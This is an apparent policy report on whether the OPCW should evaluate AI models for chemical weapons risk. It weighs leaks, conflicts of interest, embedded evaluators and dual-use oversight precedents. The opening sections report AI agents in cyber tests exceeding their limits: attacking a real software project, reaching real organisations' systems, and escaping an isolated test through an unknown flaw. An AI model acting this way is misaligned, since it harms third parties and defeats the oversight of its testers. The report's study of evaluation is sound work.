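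Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

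No agent broke out of its test environment. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. An error in some of the instructions also made the task look unsolvable by the intended route. But some agents went beyond the permitted limits even when they had everything they needed.

AISI also had no live monitoring designed for the test. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, was surprised that the institute had not limited network access. Given that choice and the missing filters, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

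Later work suggests that the attack depended on the model as well as the set-up. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 often carried on even after it had information that its targets were real people. Other models also carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, so choosing a different model would not remove the risk.

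Companies have had accidents too, often because they believed a test was isolated when it wasn't. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models reached the systems of real organisations. One model got into a production database, and malicious software from another ended up on 15 real systems (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). Anthropic blamed a third party's misconfigured test environment and paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks (CNA, *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*). In September it disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

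Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find the first three cases, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. That is about one in 47,000, compared with roughly one in 12 for UK AISI. These figures don't show that Anthropic's tests were safer in general, because UK AISI's figure comes from one difficult exercise in which all the agents had internet access, while Anthropic's covers many different runs. Two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything until the company told them.

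OpenAI disclosed a similar accident in a test with Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models. The test was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and its invented target had the same name as a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed all came from the same problem in one test scenario. SC Media distinguishes these cases from the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw.

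All these accidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where testers ask a model to break into computer systems. A chemistry test in which experts send questions and grade the written answers would carry much less risk of this kind, even with a helpful-only version. The risk would rise if the OPCW tested whether an agent could run design software or deal with suppliers and remote laboratories. An agent with a live connection might place a real order during what the testers thought was a simulation. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would not prevent this, because the danger comes from the agent's access to outside systems.

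### Attacks on the OPCW and leaks from its staff

Foreign intelligence services already target the OPCW. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped a Russian operation against it, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had set up specialised equipment near the OPCW's offices and were preparing to hack its networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018).

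At the time of the attempted cyber attack, the OPCW was investigating the nerve agent poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the attack was connected to the case, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. Forces News' *Russia's GRU Accused Of Targeting Chemical Weapons Watchdog And Porton Down* reports that the GRU was also accused of targeting Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down.

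Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was not designed to stop an attacker as determined as a state that sends officers to the building next door. Dutch counter-intelligence caught the officers before they got in, so the case is little evidence of how well the OPCW's defences would have held. If testers there had been querying a model whose weights were on another continent, a successful intruder could still have read their requests and the model's answers.

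Insiders have also leaked confidential information. In May 2019 a website published an internal OPCW engineering assessment of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, which critics used to challenge the organization's official findings. After an inquiry by outside investigators, the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concludes that two former inspectors deliberately broke the organization's secrecy rules.

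One of the two inspectors had asked university professors to help with the assessment, although his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public information, but it included material from the OPCW's most secret category. The other inspector kept discussing confidential details with staff after he had left the organisation. The investigators could not establish who had passed the assessment to the website. WikiLeaks published six more documents about the Douma investigation that November and December, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*.

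The two men refused to cooperate with the inquiry, so its report gives the OPCW's side. Russian and Syrian supporters called them whistle-blowers. Either way, both men had signed secrecy agreements, and the information still got out. The OPCW responded with more training, yearly staff declarations and a review of its confidentiality rules.

The motive in the Douma case seems to have been disagreement about a finding, and a verdict on an AI model could provoke similar disputes. A chemist who thought the Secretariat had wrongly declared a model safe might want to publish the evidence, which would be the model's most dangerous answers.

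### Spreading access to more bodies

The risk of a leak grows with the number of bodies that have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each body has a 2% chance of leaking something serious in any year. With ten bodies, the chance that none leaks in a year is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Over five years, the risk would be about 10% with one body and 64% with ten.

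This calculation assumes that every body is equally secure, that the risk is the same each year, and that leaks at different bodies are independent. It also treats all leaks as equally bad, although a stolen copy of the weights would be far worse than a leaked score.

Some bodies would be less secure than others. If nine bodies each had a 1% chance of a breach and the tenth had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18%. Excluding the tenth body would cut it to about 9%. Checking each body's security would therefore matter more than limiting the number of bodies.

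The leaks also would not be fully independent, as the problem at Irregular shows. In the extreme case, where a flaw in a shared system was the only possible cause, ten bodies would have the same 2% risk of a leak as one, but a single failure would expose the work of all ten.

On these assumptions, if three national agencies already had access, adding the OPCW would raise the yearly risk only from about 6% to 8%. But if the Secretariat sent full results to all 193 States Parties, and each government had a 2% chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak in that year would be about 98%. This figure excludes the risk that a member state would use the results for its own weapons programme, since it would receive them without a leak.

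## Where do conflicts of interest arise?

Even if nothing leaks, a test is of little use if the testers have a reason to skew the result. A conflict of interest is a stake or loyalty that could bias a person or body meant to judge impartially. It can exist without any misconduct, and the person who has it may not notice its effect. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer may be too lenient, and one that answers to the developer's opponents may be too harsh.

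### Dependence on the company under test

CAISI, UK AISI and any future OPCW team need developers' consent to get access to their models, so a developer that disliked a report could send the evaluator its next model late, with more safeguards on, or not at all. Private evaluators face the same risk, because the large AI companies can limit their access or drop them, as AP notes. Evaluators therefore have a reason to soften their criticism even if nobody has threatened them, since they can't do their work without models to test.

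There is no known clear public case of a developer cutting off an evaluator over a critical report. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the company could blame a tight schedule. There is better evidence that companies have tried to control what evaluators publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators. On 5 October they were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors.

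Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed by 8 October. The company told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve full reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

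If Anthropic applied the same terms to the OPCW, which would be a new evaluator, the company could approve or block the treaty body's report to its own member states. Redactions would also be harder to judge in chemistry than in most subjects. A reader couldn't tell whether the company had blacked out a passage because it was dangerous, commercially valuable or embarrassing.

A developer can also get a favourable result without pressuring anyone, by choosing among evaluators. Suppose three honest evaluators each have an independent 50% chance of passing a doubtful model. If the developer consults all three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance that the published report is a pass is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

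Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know which problems to look into. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would hamper evaluators whatever the reason for the dismissals.

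### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

Evaluators need people who know how to build and test frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the developers. A former employee may own shares in the company, feel loyal to old colleagues or hope to return. New officials can sell or give up their shares, but the other ties are harder to remove.

The best-known example is Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whom the Commerce Department picked to direct CAISI in April 2026. He had reportedly given up his Anthropic equity. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department, however, told Mitchell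 (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it decided to appoint Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

One argument for the removal is that it protects against bias. If a director who had just left Anthropic had found its model safer than OpenAI's, the other companies would have had reason to doubt him even if he was right. Giving up equity removes a director's financial stake, but he may still have friends at the company or hope to work there again. An agency that can't compel anyone relies on trust in its findings, so even the appearance of bias could harm it.

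Critics can equally see Burns's removal as political interference. The administration had been in an open dispute with Anthropic since February, and the reports of his removal cite his ties to Anthropic but not those to OpenAI, although CAISI tests both companies' models. A general rule against hiring from developers would have prevented his appointment. The White House could also have asked him to stay out of decisions about Anthropic, though staying out of all matters involving either former employer would have kept him from much of the unit's work.

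The political explanation fits the known facts somewhat better, but those facts come mostly from unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department has not publicly given a conflict of interest as its reason. Either way, later directors have learned that they can lose the job over a link to a company the White House dislikes. That gives them a reason to be hard on Anthropic, which is also a bias.

Under President Biden, the complaint was that officials were too close to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Those ties are a much weaker link to Anthropic than owning its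 shares or having worked there. Anthropic was a new company with nothing on sale at the time, and the staff may have agreed with the policies.

### Governments that buy and promote the models

CAISI has to promote the industry as well as test its products. NIST describes the unit as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and best practice. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, as Mitchell recounts. A unit whose success depends partly on good relations with companies will find it awkward to publish damaging results about them. National rivalry also discourages publication, since a finding that an American model is dangerous could help Chinese competitors.

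CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office, which has sharpened this concern. Critics told AP that officials could alter or mute the unit's findings out of deference to the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a better-funded evaluator could still face more pressure.

Governments are also customers of AI companies. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*. "Unrestricted" here described how the military could use the models, not a helpful-only version for testing. SAN reports that Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Hegseth then labelled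 the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI.

Anthropic challenged the government in court. In March, a federal judge in California blocked a wider ban on government use of the company's products, but on 8 April an appeals court declined to pause the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*.

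Other officials kept using and testing the company's models during the dispute. By April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos Preview. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions June reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the NSA for offensive cyber operations. The NSA's director also decides which models qualify for early testing under the June executive order.

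The NSA therefore helps to judge how dangerous these models are at hacking while it uses at least one of them to hack. It may want the most capable version to remain available, and may prefer not to disclose a weakness it can exploit. There is no public evidence that either motive has changed a test result, but outsiders cannot check because the process is confidential.

In chemistry, a defence ministry could have a similar double interest. Its officials may ask for a model without refusals to measure the danger, to use the model in their own research, or both. A developer that has just fought its government over terms of use has reason to question their motives. Separate contracts for testing and use would reduce this doubt, provided that the officials who test the model don't work for the programme that would use it.

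### What developers gain from early contact

A government test can serve as an endorsement, even if the testers didn't intend it to. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release Claude Fable 5 before export controls led it to take the model offline in June. An administration official replied that Anthropic had known users might bypass the safeguards and had released the model anyway. Both accounts could be true, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell what the approval covered.

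Endorsing a model also gives the evaluator a reason not to warn about it later, since a warning would amount to admitting that it missed something. The OPCW would need to be especially careful, because it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013 and its name would be valuable in a developer's publicity. "Tested by the OPCW" would sound like general approval, even if its staff had checked only whether the model could help beginners with known agents.

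Companies that work closely with officials can also influence the rules. Anthropic spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, up from $180,000 in an early quarter of 2024, according to The Daily Beast. It also backed AI transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, The Decoder reports in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk.

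That power would also apply to Anthropic, which counts against a purely selfish motive. Still, a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small competitor can. Amodei's four proposed subjects are also ones his company already emphasises: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The list omits chemical weapons, so lawmakers who adopted it unchanged would leave out the subject that an OPCW test would cover.

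The AI industry may get to write more of its own rules. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the White House's plans, the head of the task force may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent but industry-led body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

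Developers may also want an evaluator to scrutinize their competitors. Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also builds competing models, so it could both gain and lose from scrutiny of Anthropic. SAN reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, has accused OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to eliminate open-source competitors. An evaluator that relied on those companies for access and advice would need to be careful before declaring open-weight models the greater danger, because even a correct finding would help those companies.

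### Treaty bodies and their members

Governments could put some of the strongest pressure on the OPCW. Any national laboratory that researches protection against chemical weapons could use a list of predicted agents. Members with such laboratories might therefore push the Secretariat towards threat anticipation, which yields results they can use, and away from measuring models, which mainly helps developers and regulators. A member with a secret weapons programme would have the same preference, because the predictions could help it develop weapons. UN weapons inspections had a related problem with national intelligence services.

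Funding could also influence the choice of tests if a few members paid for a testing team through voluntary contributions. A team funded by yearly American grants would depend on Washington for its salaries as well as its access to models.

The OPCW may also become a customer of the companies it assesses, since its advisers want it to adopt AI tools. This could create a conflict of interest, though no such case is known. Suppose the OPCW moved its internal work to one company's chatbot and later found that the company's newest model gave serious help with chemical weapons. If it published the result, members might ask why the Secretariat still used that supplier, and the OPCW doesn't have the money to switch.

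The Secretariat's employment rules create another conflict. Most of its staff may serve for only about seven years, a limit meant to keep the organisation from becoming a career bureaucracy. Almost every inspector therefore has to look for another job, and Anthropic has advertised for people with their experience. An inspector in the sixth year of a contract might hesitate to criticise a likely employer. Requiring staff to wait before joining a company they had assessed would help, but the OPCW might have to pay them while they waited.

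### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in another industry provides strong evidence on what happens when inspectors stop depending on the companies they inspect. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Plants with high pollution potential had to send the regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client.

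The researchers moved about half of the trial's 473 plants, picked at random, to a new system, and the rest kept the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if these checks showed their readings were accurate.

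Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from having a more honest group of auditors.

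The plants responded by cutting emissions by a modest 0.2 standard deviations or so on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The trial changed pay, assignment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The experiment is most relevant to AI companies that choose and pay a commercial evaluator. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, so the findings about payment apply to it less. But developers provide its access to models and can withdraw it, so access can create a conflict of interest much as a fee does. Under a reform like Gujarat's, someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator and guarantee its access.

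Some features of the trial would be hard to reproduce. An auditor in Gujarat compared a physical reading with a legal limit, and a technician could repeat the measurement soon afterwards. There is no agreed limit on how much a model may help with chemical weapons, and two honest, competent teams may get different scores because one asks better questions. Random assignment also needs a large pool of evaluators, and only a handful can test frontier models. Finally, the regulator in Gujarat could punish the plants, while a more truthful report from the OPCW would have less effect on a developer that could ignore it.

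The repeat checks should carry over best. One team of evaluators could record its requests and the model's answers, and a second team could grade a random sample without seeing the first team's scores. This would expose lenient grading, but it would not reveal dangerous questions that the first team chose not to ask.

### Embedded evaluators

The companies now answer doubts about outside testing by offering to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators to Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of that month.

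The case for embedding evaluators is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if the practice is adopted, but its argument doesn't depend on Apollo being the evaluator.

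Anthropic has gone furthest so far, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to the announcement, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic had already named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, a choice that seems to conflict with that standard. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators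 shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Accenture also took part in the OPCW's expert meeting on AI in 2024, but because of its ties to Anthropic, the OPCW couldn't treat it as a neutral adviser on Claude.

Nonprofits that use their own funding avoid the direct payment, and Anthropic has discussed pilots on those terms. But a nonprofit's donors may have invested in a developer, as in the complaint about Biden's advisers, or may have strong views about how fast AI should advance.

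METR's team at Anthropic has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. An overloaded team also has to rely on the company's staff to tell it what is important, and may come to adopt their assumptions after sharing an office and a workload with them.

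To protect trade secrets, the companies have also considered barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make evaluators more dependent on the developer they work with, because losing their only developer would hurt them more than losing one of five.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI says the arrangement meets its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. According to CNA, the accord's signatories also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Members of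 such a committee may be independent of management but still owe duties to the company.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or disprove in public reports. This could leave less room for bargaining over results. The principles concern models that covertly work against their developers, but the format would also suit chemistry. A developer might claim that its model gives beginners no significant help beyond what they could find on the internet. The evaluator would then have to report on that claim, though the developer could still avoid making claims it expected to fail.

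Embedded evaluators could also displace public ones. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked AP what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. A developer that already had METR and Accenture in its offices could tell the OPCW that another test was unnecessary, even if neither had assessed chemical weapons risks.

### State rules on auditors

State lawmakers have begun writing independence rules for private AI auditors. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would make auditors enrol with a state agency and would restrict their other dealings with the companies they audit. SB 813, also from California, proposed that the state approve private bodies to assess AI models, with independence from the industry as one of the criteria. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed, also covers auditors' independence.

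These measures could rule out some of the closest commercial ties. But under both Californian proposals a developer would still choose its own auditor, which was a central weakness of the old system in Gujarat. If the state approved several bodies, they might compete for clients by being lenient. State law also can't set hiring rules for CAISI, which is a federal agency, or for UK AISI or the OPCW. Those bodies would need their own rules on shares, former employers and later jobs.

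### The shortage of independent experts

The main objection to strict rules is that they would leave too few people to do the work. According to the film *The AI Doc*, cited by Tom's Guide, more than 20,000 people are working on human-level AI and fewer than 200 on its safety. The second figure is probably too low, but safety researchers are still far outnumbered. People learn to test frontier models mostly by working with them, and the developers own the models and pay the highest salaries. Reviewers of influenza research have faced a similar problem, because the people best able to judge an experiment often work in the same field.

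Barring experts only from judging their former employers would keep many more of them eligible than barring everyone with past ties to the industry. Suppose 40 people in the world could run a good test, and 30 of them have worked for one of five developers, six for each. The broader ban would leave ten people to test every model, while the narrower rule would leave 34 for each developer. Some of those 34 would have worked for a competitor and might be too harsh, so a team should mix people with different backgrounds and publish their ties.

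If the OPCW tested a model, a ban on ties to AI companies would exclude few chemical weapons specialists, who have usually worked for governments, at least until the companies hire more of them. It would exclude most of the people who know how to get the best performance out of a model. The OPCW could therefore apply the ban to the chemists who grade the answers and write the conclusions, and a looser rule to the engineers who run the model. For the chemists, loyalty to the defence laboratories that trained them would be a bigger concern than ties to AI companies.

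## What do earlier cases of dual-use oversight show?

Governments have long let outsiders examine dangerous or secret things under strict conditions. Four cases resemble a treaty body testing an unrestricted model: an American panel's review of two unpublished bird flu papers, the OPCW's inspections of chemical plants, the United Nations' search for weapons in Iraq, and a plan for international inspectors to check plutonium from nuclear warheads without learning the warheads' design. No inspector in these cases is known to have revealed how to make a weapon. More harm came from doubts about who ran a review, and from a government that used inspections to spy.

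### The review of the bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that doesn't spread easily between people but kills over 50% of the few it infects, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2011 two research teams reported modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu might spread among humans. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had commissioned and funded the work to learn how the virus might start to spread among people.

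The teams submitted their papers to Science and Nature, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read them before publication. Eight members received the manuscripts by courier in October, with instructions to protect and then destroy them after the review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen advisers and non-voting members. They spent five and a half weeks on the papers and held more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which approved scientists and health officials could receive separately.

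The board had never recommended a restriction before. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) describes the recommendations as "non-binding", so the researchers and journals could have ignored them. The board was therefore an evaluator with no power to impose restrictions, like CAISI or UK AISI.

The plan to redact the papers failed because nobody had a system for deciding who could see the missing details and stopping those people from passing them on. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board in March 2012 that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Officials in countries where H5N1 was a serious problem, such as Indonesia, also saw redaction as the United States withholding information they needed. The board therefore had to recommend publishing either all of each paper or none of it.

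NSABB met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some changes. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority thought Fouchier's data would directly enable misuse, because his viruses seemed to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the natural strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance could use the data soon. The health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

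All 18 voters read the same manuscript and questioned the same author, yet they disagreed about what his virus could do. Experts testing an AI model could also disagree, because whether information is "enabling" depends on what an unknown person could do with it.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, then accused NIH of arranging the March meeting to produce its result. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from the research centre he directs, summarises his letter. He complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports an NIH official's reply that Osterholm hadn't commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, and that he had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself.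 The second point is weak, because a board member arguing his own case doesn't replace evidence from a disinterested expert.

NIH had paid for both studies, managed the board and funded some board members' research. Michael Imperiale, a member who favoured publishing both papers, told Nature (in an article reprinted by Scientific American) that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". New information from the authors and the failure of the redaction plan could explain the board's reversal without any pressure from NIH. But because the funder ran the review, outsiders had reason to suspect even a sound decision.

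The board seems to have kept the manuscripts secret, but Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Osterholm's letter, part of a dispute over procedure, leaked within days. The leak made public a further result that Fouchier had disclosed in the closed meeting but not in his paper.

The comparison with AI has limits. A board can read a whole paper, but not everything a model might write. Cutting a passage from a paper removes it for every reader, whereas a model's safeguards usually leave the knowledge in the weights. The timing is more similar. The board saw the work only after the teams had done the experiments, and it noted that reviewers should deal with such problems early in a project. Testing a finished model a few weeks before release also comes late in the process.

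### US policy since the bird flu review

Epstein lists ten policies, laws and pauses that followed between 2012 and 2024. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and their colleagues stopped the most contentious experiments for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012, the government told federal agencies to look for seven kinds of risky result in research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. From 2013, the health department reviewed the riskiest bird flu proposals at a level above the agency that would fund them, partly to reduce the conflict of interest. Proposals the department refused could not be funded.

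The 2013 rules also set seven conditions for such research. Epstein thinks the most important is that the virus could arise through natural evolution, a condition he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If nature is very unlikely to produce a virus, research on it gives people little protection, and the main danger is that the virus escapes from the laboratory that made it.

A chemical weapons agency that used a model to predict new agents would have trouble meeting a similar condition, because it would be looking for substances that nobody has made. It could argue that its work isn't the only source of danger, since other people have access to similar software. Predictions also can't infect anyone the way an escaped pathogen can, although a list of them can leak.

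In 2014 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported safety lapses that included shipments of live anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox virus. These lapses showed that even prestigious laboratories can be careless with dangerous material. The government stopped funding some experiments that October, introduced a new review system in 2017 and rewrote the rules in 2024. None of these policies covered research done without government money. The same gap would be serious for AI, because private companies build nearly all frontier models.

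The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could significantly harm society. It replaces the 2024 policy, according to ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office. An "independent third-party review body" will examine proposals that might fall under the ban and should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. It can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

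The new body only partly addresses the complaint about NIH, because the agencies that fund the research will also set up the body. Its independence will depend on who chooses and pays its members. It will have 90 days, which is more than AI testers usually get and three times the maximum that developers can offer the government under the June 2026 executive order on AI.

The policy doesn't prohibit research done purely on computers, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern takes part. Using an AI model to design an agent is therefore mostly outside the ban until someone proposes to make the agent. A White House group will monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

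Microbiologists have criticised the ban for putting useful research at risk. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the ban will make the United States less able to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP gives mid-November 2026 as the implementation date, but agencies have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their guidance. Mid-November matches the policy's deadline for listing foreign entities of concern.

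### Inspections of chemical plants

Under the chemical weapons treaty, OPCW inspectors visit plants where companies keep trade secrets. A plant's temperatures, yields and catalysts can be worth a great deal to a competitor, so the chemical industry had strong reasons to resist inspections, but governments consulted it during the negotiations. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the diplomats in Geneva, and in 1989 governments and companies met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. From the late 1980s, governments also held trial inspections at working plants to find out what inspectors needed to see and what information companies needed to protect.

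Without such agreement, a treaty can go without inspectors, as the biological weapons treaty still does. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying that treaty because of concerns about proprietary information, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

The main compromise in the chemical treaty is managed access. Inspectors must see enough to judge whether a site complies, and the host can shield what isn't relevant to that judgment. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, the host may, for example, remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. It may also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's schedules or their breakdown products.

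Suppose a company has a valuable process in one part of a building, and inspectors want to know whether it makes a listed chemical there. The company can cover the control panel and let the inspectors take a sample from the pipe next to it. If it refuses the sample too, to protect its secrets, the host state must still make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' suspicion another way, for example with production records.

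The treaty describes managed access in most detail for challenge inspections, which a member can request if it suspects another of cheating. The accused state can't refuse a challenge inspection, as Wasil and colleagues explain, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The thousands of routine visits to industrial sites show that companies can tolerate inspectors, but the visits are weaker evidence of how managed access would work when the host has something to hide.

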